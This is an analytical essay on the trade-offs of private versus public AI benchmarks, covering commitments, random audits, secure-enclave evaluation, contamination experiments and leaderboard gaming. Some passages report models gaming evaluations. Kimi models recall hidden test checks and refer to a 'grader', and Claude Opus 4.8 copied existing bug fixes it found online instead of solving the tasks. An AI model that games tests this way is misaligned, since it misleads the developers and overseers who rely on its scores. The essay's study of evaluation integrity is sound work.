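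*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts its questions online or sends them "over the wire" to a model, rather than relying on developers' promises not to keep the questions. By that rule, most private tests of commercial models count as leaked after their first use. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, since a developer that could have kept the questions may not have done so. It also suits Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Kaggle and recommend competitions with a steady supply of new tasks. They accept that outsiders could then repeat the procedure but not the exact test.

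Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because testers can run them on their own machines. With other models, a private test can leak whenever someone uses it. Outsiders can't inspect the questions in either case. Test makers have several ways to reduce these two problems, but most address only one.

### A public sample matched to the hidden set

The simplest way to let outsiders inspect a private test is to publish part of it. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) released 10% of the 6,000 questions in Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall. They chose the sample to match the full test's mix of 42 topics and to give models about the same scores as the full test. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between public and private scores across 86 models, with public scores 0.2 points lower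 on average.

The company picked the sample to produce this agreement, so it is less impressive than it looks. A reader who runs the sample can see what the questions are like and check roughly whether a model's published score is right. But an owner that knew about some faulty questions could leave them all out of the sample and still match the scores closely. The "ambiguous or erroneous questions" that Artificial Analysis revised in October were in the part it had kept private, where outsiders could not find them. The sample is also too small to show how a model does on one topic, since it has 600 questions across 42 topics, or about 14 each.

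Publishing the design gives critics more to examine. The score is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions, so a model that refused every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues note that this would have placed it fourth out of the 36 models they tested, since only three scored above zero. The best model now scores 67, so refusing everything no longer looks good. They also disclose that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions, which might favour models from the same family. Readers can weigh both problems without seeing the private questions, but they still can't tell whether the answer key is wrong for any particular one.

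### Committing to a test in advance

An owner of a secret test could also change it after seeing the scores. A cryptographic commitment, such as the digital fingerprint that Cheng and colleagues want test authors to publish, prevents this. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private testing, compares a commitment to a locked box holding a value, which the owner can open later. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the contents from the outside, and binding, so that the owner can't open it to show something else.

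The usual tool is a hash function, a formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard one, produces 64 characters. Suppose a test has one multiple-choice question, and the answer is B.

1. Before the test, the owner runs SHA-256 on "B" and publishes the result, which starts with df7e70e5.
2. One model answers B and another answers C.
3. The owner, who would like the second model to win, announces that the answer was C all along.
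4. Anyone can run SHA-256 on "C" and get a result that starts with 6b23c0d5. It doesn't match, so the owner must have changed the answer.

This commitment is binding, because nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint. But it doesn't hide the answer, because a developer could run SHA-256 on A, B, C and D before the test and see which one matches. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random string, called a salt, to the answer before hashing it, and reveals the salt only along with the answer. For a real test, the owner would hash the questions, the answers and the grading code.

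The hash shows that the test hasn't changed since the owner published the hash, but not that the questions are good. If the answer key lists B when the correct answer is D, the hash will still match. The hash also doesn't show that the owner kept the test away from a favoured developer or reported the scores honestly. An owner that never reveals the test has shown nothing, and an owner that publishes hashes of five tests can reveal only the one with the most convenient result. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), which considers comparing models on a dataset that outsiders never see, calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum".

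Some tests are too dangerous to publish in full even after use. For these, *Hashmarks* (2023) suggests publishing the questions with only hashes of the answers. Someone who already knows an answer can hash it to check that it matches, but the published hash reveals very little to anyone else. The hash function is deliberately slow, which makes it harder to find an answer by guessing. This works only if each answer has one exact wording and there are too many possible answers to try them all. Even then, the published questions could show an attacker which steps experts think are important.

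### Letting chance pick the sample

A commitment can also fix the main weakness of a public sample, which is that the owner chooses it. In *TRUCE*, the owner commits to every question separately, and an auditor then picks some at random for the owner to open. This should satisfy the auditor, but everyone else has to trust that the auditor picked fairly.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a public random number, instead of an auditor, to choose which questions the owner must reveal. The owner first hashes each question with a separate salt and registers the list of hashes with several independent servers. The random number comes a few seconds later from a randomness beacon, a network of organisations that jointly publishes a new one every three seconds. The owner couldn't have known the number when it fixed the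 list, and anyone can recompute the selection afterwards. If the owner fails to produce a chosen question, that question counts as faulty.

The table shows how likely the lottery is to pick at least one faulty question when the owner must reveal 100 out of 1,000.

| Faulty questions in the 1,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance if the owner can secretly draw five times and show the best |
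|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Almost none |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 50 | Over 99% | 98% |

The last column matters because an owner could register the same test several times with different salts and get a different draw each time. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the owner and the people relying on the audit agree on a name for the test in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. This works as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

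The lottery only picks the questions, and reviewers still have to find any flaws in them. It also covers only the questions on the list, so it can't show that the owner left nothing out. Each revealed question has to be replaced, so a 10% draw from FrontierCode would mean replacing 14 tasks, or about 560 hours of work at the original rate. Karamuk and colleagues have tested the system only on their own machines, though they plan to use it for a video benchmark shared between institutions.

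### A sealed exam

Another way to deal with leaks is to use each question only once. *LLM Olympiad* proposes an exam modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems secret until the contest and publish them afterwards.

The organisers would first publish the rules, including the answer format, time limits and permitted tools, but would keep even the types of task private. A small committee would collect tasks from outside contributors, who could not enter models themselves. It would then encrypt the tasks and publish a hash of the encrypted file. Developers would freeze their entries before anyone ran the test, and the organisers would run every entry in the same harness. Afterwards the organisers would release the tasks, the grading code and the harness.

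Freezing the entries would stop a developer from trying many versions and publishing the best, as Meta reportedly did on Chatbot Arena, because the developer would have to choose one version before seeing any tasks. With entries frozen, it also wouldn't matter much if a developer's servers stored the questions, since the organisers would publish them soon afterwards.

Models available only through a developer's online service would still be harder to trust, because the developer could change the model during the exam or quietly give it extra tools. *LLM Olympiad* suggests repeating a few questions to see whether the answers shift, but this wouldn't catch a developer that used the same hidden help throughout. The paper therefore recommends reporting these models separately from the ones the organisers run themselves.

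With only a handful of tasks, the ranking would also depend partly on which skills the committee happened to include. An error in the shared harness could affect every entry, so the organisers would have to fix it and rerun them all.

Nobody has held this Olympiad yet, but a mathematics project called First Proof has come close. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved the problems but not yet published the solutions. Nature reported that in a trial round in February, anyone could try the problems on any AI system, and there was no independent way to rule out human help. For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves, without human help, and 30 mathematicians checked the answers. Abouzaid and Srivastava then released the problems, the human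 and AI solutions, the referees' reports and the logs.

Outsiders can therefore check almost everything about the second batch, but grading ten problems took 30 experts. Sealed exams are also of limited use to a buyer choosing between current models, because a model released in August has no score from an exam held in June.

### Testing inside a locked computer

Double-blind evaluation aims to let testers reuse a private test without leaking it. It relies on secure enclaves, protected areas in some computer chips that encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Each chip also uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of the software it is running. Before sending confidential data, someone can check the signature and the hash to make sure that the chip is genuine and is running the software they expect.

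*Double Blind Evals* describes the procedure:

1. Either the developer or the evaluator rents a machine with an enclave and starts it.
2. Both check the signed hash against the software they have agreed to use.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each reviews and approves the other's code. Either can black out secret lines, provided that a tool confirms that those lines use only approved functions that can't send data out.
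5. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for this kind of shared computing, describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2, an old and very small open-source model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and the test had five questions.

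Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first test of a commercial model in August. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a small one from 2025 and ran on a single Nvidia chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

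The tests ran from start to finish. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. *Double Blind Evals* gives no scores, so the pilot shows that the method can work but not how safe the model is.

The method also looks affordable. *Double Blind Evals* puts the extra computing cost below 5%, citing Nvidia. An earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), ran a small model in an enclave on ordinary processors. It cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on a graphics chip and was about 100 times slower.

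The pilot still left AVERI relying on Google in several ways. Google couldn't run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because the process uses private signing keys. Google's services sign and verify the report of what the enclave is running.

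*Double Blind Evals* says the protection holds as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude to break it. In this pilot, Google both developed the model and provided the cloud. To read the questions, it would have had to tamper with its own security systems, which is much harder than reading a server log. Still, an evaluator worried about Google in particular would do better to use another company's cloud.

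Legal agreements and code review took the most time. The pilot also didn't attempt to run a model across many chips working together, which the largest models need. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has since taken an interest in this kind of testing, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces its joint research agreement with OpenMined.

Schnabl and colleagues add a useful step, in which the enclave publishes a signed record linking hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. Users could later check that the model answering them is the one that produced the score. If the owner released the questions, anyone could check that they were the ones used in the test. But because the enclave holds both the model and the questions, a single breach could leak both.

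### What the two sides still object to

Advocates of full openness, who point to projects like HELM, reply that readers can't spot a bad question from design documents. SWE-bench Verified supports their argument. Engineers had already screened every task, yet OpenAI found about 82 faulty ones by reading the tasks themselves.

Publishing a random sample of the tasks would answer much of this objection. If the test had been private and its owner had revealed 50 of the 500 tasks at random, the sample would probably have included about eight of the 82 faulty ones. Reviewers would still have had to recognise the faults, and OpenAI needed several engineers per task to do that.

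A random sample is much less useful for ranking models with close scores. Ten faulty questions out of 1,000 are enough to create a one-point lead, and a 10% sample has a 35% chance of missing all ten. Readers could then be fairly confident that a private test was sound overall, but not that the top model deserved its rank.

Advocates of secrecy object that developers can tune their models to a published scoring rule. Truong and colleagues say that Chatbot Arena's fixed public rating formula encourages developers to tune models to the site, and conclude that test makers should hide such formulas along with the questions. But they also say that a public design should explain the scoring criteria and how scores are derived, and they don't say how a test maker could do both.

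Whether publishing a scoring rule does harm depends on what the rule rewards. In AA-Omniscience, a right answer gains a point and a wrong one loses a point, so answering raises a model's score on average only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Training for this rule produces a model that more often declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong, which is what the test is meant to encourage. On Chatbot Arena, Meta only needed to see which of its versions scored highest, so hiding the formula wouldn't have stopped it. Allowing one entry per model would have been a better remedy.

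Hiding the rule can also make results less accurate when the tester doesn't know what the people being tested believe the rule to be, according to research cited by Truong and colleagues. They also cite work finding that when people pool what they learn about a hidden rule within their groups, some groups end up better placed to improve than others. In AI testing, this would probably favour large developers, which submit many models and can compare the scores, over a small company submitting its first model.

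## Do private tests keep scores honest?

Test makers accept the drawbacks of secrecy because they think public questions inflate scores. This is clearly true in the extreme case, since Hasan and colleagues trained a tiny model on the answers and it beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Few developers would go that far, so leaderboard readers need to know how many points a more ordinary leak adds and whether hiding the questions prevents that gain.

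### How much a leak adds

The most direct way to measure how much contamination raises scores is to train a model on test questions deliberately. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes such an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. One version was trained on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of every question from six maths and science tests. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% on those tests and the clean one 42.5%, so the leak added about 11 points. A third version, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples and no test questions, averaged 61.2%, although the contaminated version still beat it on two of the six tests.

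*CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) found a bigger effect on single questions. Opoku and Banahene leaked 100 public maths questions into the training data of four models. The models' accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with questions that had not been leaked. When the leaked questions were reworded with the same numbers and answers, the models still did 19 points better.

Outside auditors often check for contamination by rewording a question and seeing whether the model does worse. Here that check would have detected only about 6 of the 25 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that it misses 76% of the gain from contamination, though with only four models the uncertainty runs from 50% to 113%. When they ran the check on five open models, they found no sign of contamination, but their rule for flagging it detects a planted ten-point advantage only 5% to 11% of the time,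 so a clean result from such an audit is very weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

An earlier experiment had the opposite result for reworded problems. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as uncontaminated ones. With around 100, they scored nearly the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to roughly zero.

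The most likely reason for the difference is what the models could already do. The largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained had 344 million parameters and could not do competition maths at all, so it could only recite answers. The models that Opoku and Banahene used had presumably learned some arithmetic before the leak, so they could connect a reworded question with the answer they had seen. Commercial models are much more like the second group, which suggests that rewording old questions is a weak defence against contamination and a weak test for it.

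The share of training data taken up by the test also matters. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read), or 2% of the training data of the largest of these models. An accidental leak into a commercial model's far larger training data would be a much smaller share. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fresh text dilutes the effect and that larger models gain more from the same number of copies, so their results are hard to extrapolate to a commercial model.

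### Leaks in released models

Deliberate leaks show what contamination can do, but researchers have also found leaks that were unplanned, or at least undeclared, in models that companies have released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered.

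Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order, with the correct answers. In one coding problem it reproduced the original author's typo, "examble". It recited 96% of HumanEval, a coding test, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When the researchers marked every recited question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last. Xiaomi's model lost 5.0 points, and those from DeepSeek and Tencent lost 1.5 and 1.3.

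These losses don't measure how much scores were inflated, because a model might have solved a recited question anyway. On GSM8K, the adjustment cut the score of Baidu's ERNIE from 91.2% to 17.2%. But ERNIE recited all but 19.9% of the questions, so it must have got about 86% of the unrecited ones right, compared with 92% of the recited ones. If the unrecited questions are a fair sample of its real ability, the leak added about 5 points, not the 74 that the adjustment removed. They may not be a fair sample, since ERNIE could have trained on all of GSM8K without being able to recite all of it. The recitation proves that the test was in the training data, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

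A better way to estimate the benefit is to write a new test of the same kind. Opoku and Banahene cite GSM1k, a 2024 set of new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K for some families of models and hardly any lower for others.

So for most released models, a leak seems to add between zero and about ten points. That is enough to reorder close rivals, but not to make a poor model look like a leading one. Ordinary mistakes can change scores by as much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, until August 2025, a widely used grading program marked about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions wrong. Outsiders could find this error because the program was public.

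### What the jump from version 4.3 to version 5 can show

The Artificial Analysis index seemed to provide a natural experiment in October 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index. Three days later, version 5 of the index came out with more weight on private tests, and Astra was 11 points ahead. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) had grown from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12. One possible explanation is that open-weight developers had been training for the public tests and that the private tests revealed this.

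The launch announcement from Artificial Analysis gives enough figures to see where much of the gap came from.

| Test | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the 12-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 59% | 34% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 46% | Probably 28% or less | Probably 2.7 or more |
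| CritPt v2, hard subset | Private selection | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Public | 67% or less | 67% | Zero or less |

Two public tests account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. Kimi's FrontierCode score is a guess, based on Artificial Analysis naming a different open-weight model, at 28%, as the best on that test. Even so, private questions are unlikely to explain most of the gap. If Moonshot had been gaming public tests in general, Kimi should have done well on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of a long-public exam, but it did badly.

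Version 5 also spreads all models further apart. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest reasoning settings grew from 10 points in version 4.3 to 20 in version 5, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 5.5 grew from 20 to 29. A model has the same training data at every setting, so contamination can't easily explain the wider gaps. If version 5 widens the gap between two models by the same factor, roughly 1.5 to 2, the old 3-point gap would grow to about 4 to 6 points even if no one had cheated.

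Part of the wider gap comes from dropping easy questions, such as the 30 left out of CritPt's hard subset. Opus leads Kimi by 16 points on the remaining 40. If both models solved all 30 easy questions, the gap on all 70 would be about 9 points.

That leaves perhaps 6 points, which the change in subject matter may well explain. Version 5 dropped three tests and added one on scientific work at a command line, where most open-weight models scored under 10%. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models on one set of tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." A test written in late 2026 is likely to include tasks the best models have only just learned to do, and a model a few months behind will look weakest on those tasks. The gap looks less dramatic when measured in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are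 Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December.

None of this clears Moonshot. Kimi leads the field on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where researchers have also found signs that it remembers the hidden checks. Models can't see these checks while they work, but the test itself is public. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention how high or low each voice may go. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi, when asked to list its instructions, gave all four vocal ranges that the checks use. While solving tasks normally, it stated a hidden rule on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

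If Kimi solved all nine of those tasks only because it remembered the rule, this would have added about 14 points to its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score and 1.4 points to its index score. It may also have remembered rules without stating them, because when the researchers prompted it to list its instructions, it included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks. This is good evidence of contamination on one public test, but the effect is too small to account for a 12-point gap on the index.

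Two other pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. On 89 coding tasks that other researchers had slightly altered, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, but the altered tasks might simply be harder. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that Kimi K3 performed like a much older Claude model on the company's biology tests, although its coding scores rivalled the leaders', and that it constantly referred to a "grader" even when there wasn't one. Kimi K3 could be worse at biology than at coding for legitimate reasons. The references to a grader are harder to dismiss, because they suggest that training taught the model to look for whatever earns marks.

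The October revision of AA-Omniscience has the same problem as the new index. Scores fell by 2 points on average but by a median of only 0.6, so a few models must have dropped a long way while most barely moved. That could be because a few developers had trained on the public sample, which made up 10% of the old test. A model that scored 30 on the private questions and had memorised the whole sample would have scored 37 overall, and would lose those 7 points when the sample was removed. But Artificial Analysis also revised faulty questions, added new ones and removed easy ones, which lowers scores by itself. If the company had rescored every model after each change, it would have learned how much the public sample had raised scores.

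### How a hidden test leaks through use

Even a test that never appears on the web becomes less secret as people run it through the online services that Truong and colleagues warn about. The makers of closed models receive all the questions, while the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have to see them. If any developers train on stored questions, this unintended bias will gradually make private tests favour closed models. It can't explain the FrontierCode 2.0 results in version 5, because Cognition launched that test on the same day as the index.

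Private tests sometimes have public answers. A model with internet access may be able to look up how programmers fixed a real bug. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor checked for this on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved at its maximum setting, it had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Its scores dropped sharply once Cursor cut off most internet access and hid the projects' later history. SWE-bench Pro's questions are public, but hiding them would have made no difference, since the model was searching for the bug, not the test. Cursor sells coding tools built on several companies' models, so it has some commercial interest in the subject, though not an obvious one in this result.

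Scores can also leak information about a private test. Someone can submit an entry, see its score, revise the entry in response and resubmit until it fits the particular questions in the test. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

A developer can raise its score on a hidden test without seeing the questions or knowing the subject, if it can submit many times and learn each score. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, it could submit sheets of random answers, keep those that score above 50%, and reverse every answer on those that score below 50%. It would then answer each question with the majority answer across all the sheets. Each sheet is only slightly better than chance, but their small advantages add up when combined.

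| Sheets submitted | Score of the best single sheet | Score of the majority answer | True ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

In *The Ladder* (2015), Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed that an attack of this kind can make the error on an ordinary leaderboard, which reports a precise score for every submission, grow in proportion to the square root of k/n, where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. Picking the best of many unrelated attempts is much less harmful, because the error then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k.

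Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The developer would then learn nothing from most random answer sheets. With 1,000 questions, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard by up to ten, but raises the value of the formula for their guaranteed limit on error by only about 12%. The drawback is that a developer who makes a small but real improvement doesn't find out.

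Cynthia Dwork and colleagues tackled the same problem in *The reusable holdout* (2015). They simulated an analyst who tried to predict random labels, keeping whichever variables looked useful on both the training data and a separate hidden set. The resulting predictor appeared to be 63% accurate on the hidden set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Their fix is to answer the analyst from the training data when the two sets roughly agree, and otherwise from the hidden data with some random noise added. The analyst can then learn that a pattern was false without learning much about the hidden data.

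Real competitors seem to do much less damage than these examples show is possible. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, many of which had many submissions, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most entrants were trying to build a better model rather than work out the test answers. Guessing also works far less well when the answer is a computer program than when it is yes or no.

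This suggests that stored questions are a bigger danger than leaked scores for the private tests in an AI index, at least while developers get few attempts. Cognition offers to run FrontierCode for any developer, and it could easily protect itself by limiting the number of runs, rounding the results and withholding which tasks a model passed.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of 27

Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, shows what can happen when developers get many attempts. Users make up the questions on the spot, so nobody can train on them in advance, which should have made the Arena hard to game.

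In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported that the site let some large companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the scores they liked. For example, Meta tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4, a case *Double Blind Evals* also cites. Several people on Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies, but the figures came largely from the site's own data.

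Luck alone makes it worthwhile to test many variants and report the best. Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and each score is the true level plus random error. Any one variant has only about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true level. Most of this gain comes from the first few variants, since the best of five is already 1.2 standard errors too high on average and the best of ten is 1.5.

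After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's Chatbot Arena rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 13 points by luck. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, the copies' ratings ended up about 17 points apart. Picking the best of several variants can also inflate scores on fixed private tests. FrontierCode has 132 tasks with three attempts each, so a model that passes 46% of the time has a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The best of 27 equal variants could therefore score 5 points too high, which is more than Opus's 4-point lead on that test in October.

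Meta's variants differed in quality, and choosing the best one is a sensible way to develop a product. The bigger distortion was that Meta promoted a special version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. When the site's operators added the version that the public could download, it ranked 32nd. A 13-point gain from luck can't explain so large a drop.

The other complaint was unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 open-weight models together received under 30%. Users' questions on the site resemble one another, so training on past questions helps a model answer future ones. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Even if a test's questions are hidden, developers who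 have seen more questions of the same kind have an advantage.

The site's operators disputed some of the figures, including the small share reported for open models. They said that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public, that any developer could submit variants, and that it made no sense to list models nobody could use. They also argued, correctly, that the advantage from a lucky start shrinks as new votes come in. If a model gained 13 points by luck on its first 3,000 votes and then collected 27,000 more, the advantage would fall to about 1 point. But many people read a leaderboard on the day a model launches, when the advantage is largest.

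The operators revised their rules in April 2025, after saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a customised model. Better labels help readers see which model earned a score, but they don't reduce the effect of luck. To limit that effect, Singh and colleagues wanted a cap on private variants and a ban on withdrawing scores. Publishing how many variants a company had tried would also have helped, since readers could then subtract the likely bonus from luck.

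### An experiment that could settle it

Most of the evidence so far compares tests that differ in several ways at once. A better experiment would randomly divide a single pool of questions into three parts. The tester would publish the first part, use the second as an ordinary private test, and keep the third sealed, opening a portion of it once a year. The tester would run every new model on the first two parts with the same harness and settings, and on each portion of the third when it is opened.

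If models do better on the public part than the private part, publication is inflating scores. If they do better on the private part than on the newly opened slice, the private questions are leaking through use. Random division won't make the parts exactly equal in difficulty, so the tester should first score some models released before the questions existed. Any gap in those models' scores comes from differences in difficulty, and the tester can subtract it from later results.

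The first half of this experiment has a precedent in *GIM*, where the typical difference between a model's public and private results was well within the margin of error. That is about what we would expect from honest scores, and it shows that test makers can build matching halves. But the comparison dates from the test's release, when developers had had little chance to train on the public half. Repeating it with models released a year or two later would be much more informative. Artificial Analysis could do the same with the new public sample of AA-Omniscience, which it matched to the private questions. If models released in 2027 start to do noticeably better on the sample, contamination is the likely explanation.

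The test would have to be large. With 500 questions in each part, the gap between one model's public and private scores has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which could hide most real contamination. With 2,000 in each part, the margin falls to about 3 points. Pooling many models from one developer would narrow it further, and the pooled gap might matter more than any single model's, since a developer's habits probably affect all of its models.

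Running the third part safely is the hardest step. A slice that goes to a developer's servers is no longer sealed, so the tester would have to retire it after one round, use a secure enclave, or restrict the comparison to open-weight models. The last option is cheap and could start immediately, but it leaves out closed models, whose developers are the ones that receive the private questions.

Models could also learn real skills from the public part. In one of Opoku and Banahene's experiments on small models, training on leaked arithmetic questions helped about as much on questions that had not leaked as on those that had. Such gains would raise scores on all three parts and leave no gap between them to detect. A tester could reasonably count the gains as ability if they also appeared on someone else's maths test.

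## Can trusted insiders stand in for publication?

That experiment would need a tester whom rival developers trust, because only the tester would see the private and sealed questions. Every secret test has the same problem, because readers who can't inspect a method have to rely on someone who can. That is usually the test's owner, which may have other business with the companies it tests.

### Owners with other interests

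Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written several hundred original problems for it, and Epoch kept nearly all of them private. The best models solved fewer than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said the model had solved about 25%.

The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which Epoch had not mentioned before. In January 2025, after people asked about the support, Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to most of them and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder to be able to tell the contributors. Some mathematicians had written problems without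 knowing that an AI developer would receive them.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch's safeguard was a hold-out set of 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other problems than on those 50, the most likely explanation would be that it had trained on the answers. But the set is so small that, for a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on those 50 and on 250 others has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The hold-out set would catch a model that doubled its score by memorising answers, but it could easily miss one that gained ten points.

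Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI reported in December. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have allowed its model more computing time, and the set of problems had changed. None of this shows that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath. The harm was that people read the 25% in December without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers.

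Access also gives a developer a more ordinary advantage, because it can look for errors in the problems and solutions and has more reason to report the ones that lower its own model's score. When FrontierMath launched, Epoch said that a second review of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. At that rate, about 15 of the 300 problems would have errors, or 5 points on the benchmark. If the owner corrects only the problems that the developer reports, the developer's score will tend to rise more than its rivals' scores. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but an owner can prevent it by checking a random sample of the other problems each time it accepts a correction.

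Scale AI's ordinary business creates a conflict of interest, because it sells training data and also runs the SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini (2025) pointed out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that Scale listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models. In June 2025 Meta, which also develops models, bought 49% of the company.

Scale's customers could benefit even if everyone involved were honest. The experts who write training answers may share the tastes of the experts who grade the test, or be the same people. A model that learned from them will then tend to write answers that the graders like.

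Bansal and Maini simulated a mild version of this, in which no test questions leak. They imagined two data companies, Alpha and Beta, with GPT-4o playing Alpha's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing Beta's, because the two models had almost equal ratings on Chatbot Arena. Each company answered the same 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's, then had both copies respond to 805 new queries. Each company judged which response to each query was better.

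| Judge | Preferred the model that Alpha trained | Preferred the model that Beta trained |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha (GPT-4o) | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Beta (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Alpha's judge rated the two models almost equal, while Beta's judge clearly preferred Beta's model. Converted into Chatbot Arena-style ratings, these results put Alpha's model 7 points ahead under Alpha's judge and 81 points behind under Beta's. Switching judges changed the rating of Alpha's model by 44 points, more than three times what Meta could have expected to gain by luck from picking the best of 27 equally good versions.

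Each judge gave its own company's model about 6 percentage points more than the average of the two judges did, though the experiment can't show which judge was right. The difference is too large to be chance, but the experts were language models, which tend to favour text like their own, and human graders may do this less. Bansal and Maini say they did not see the effect in SEAL's actual rankings. Maini also worked at DatologyAI, another company in the training-data business.

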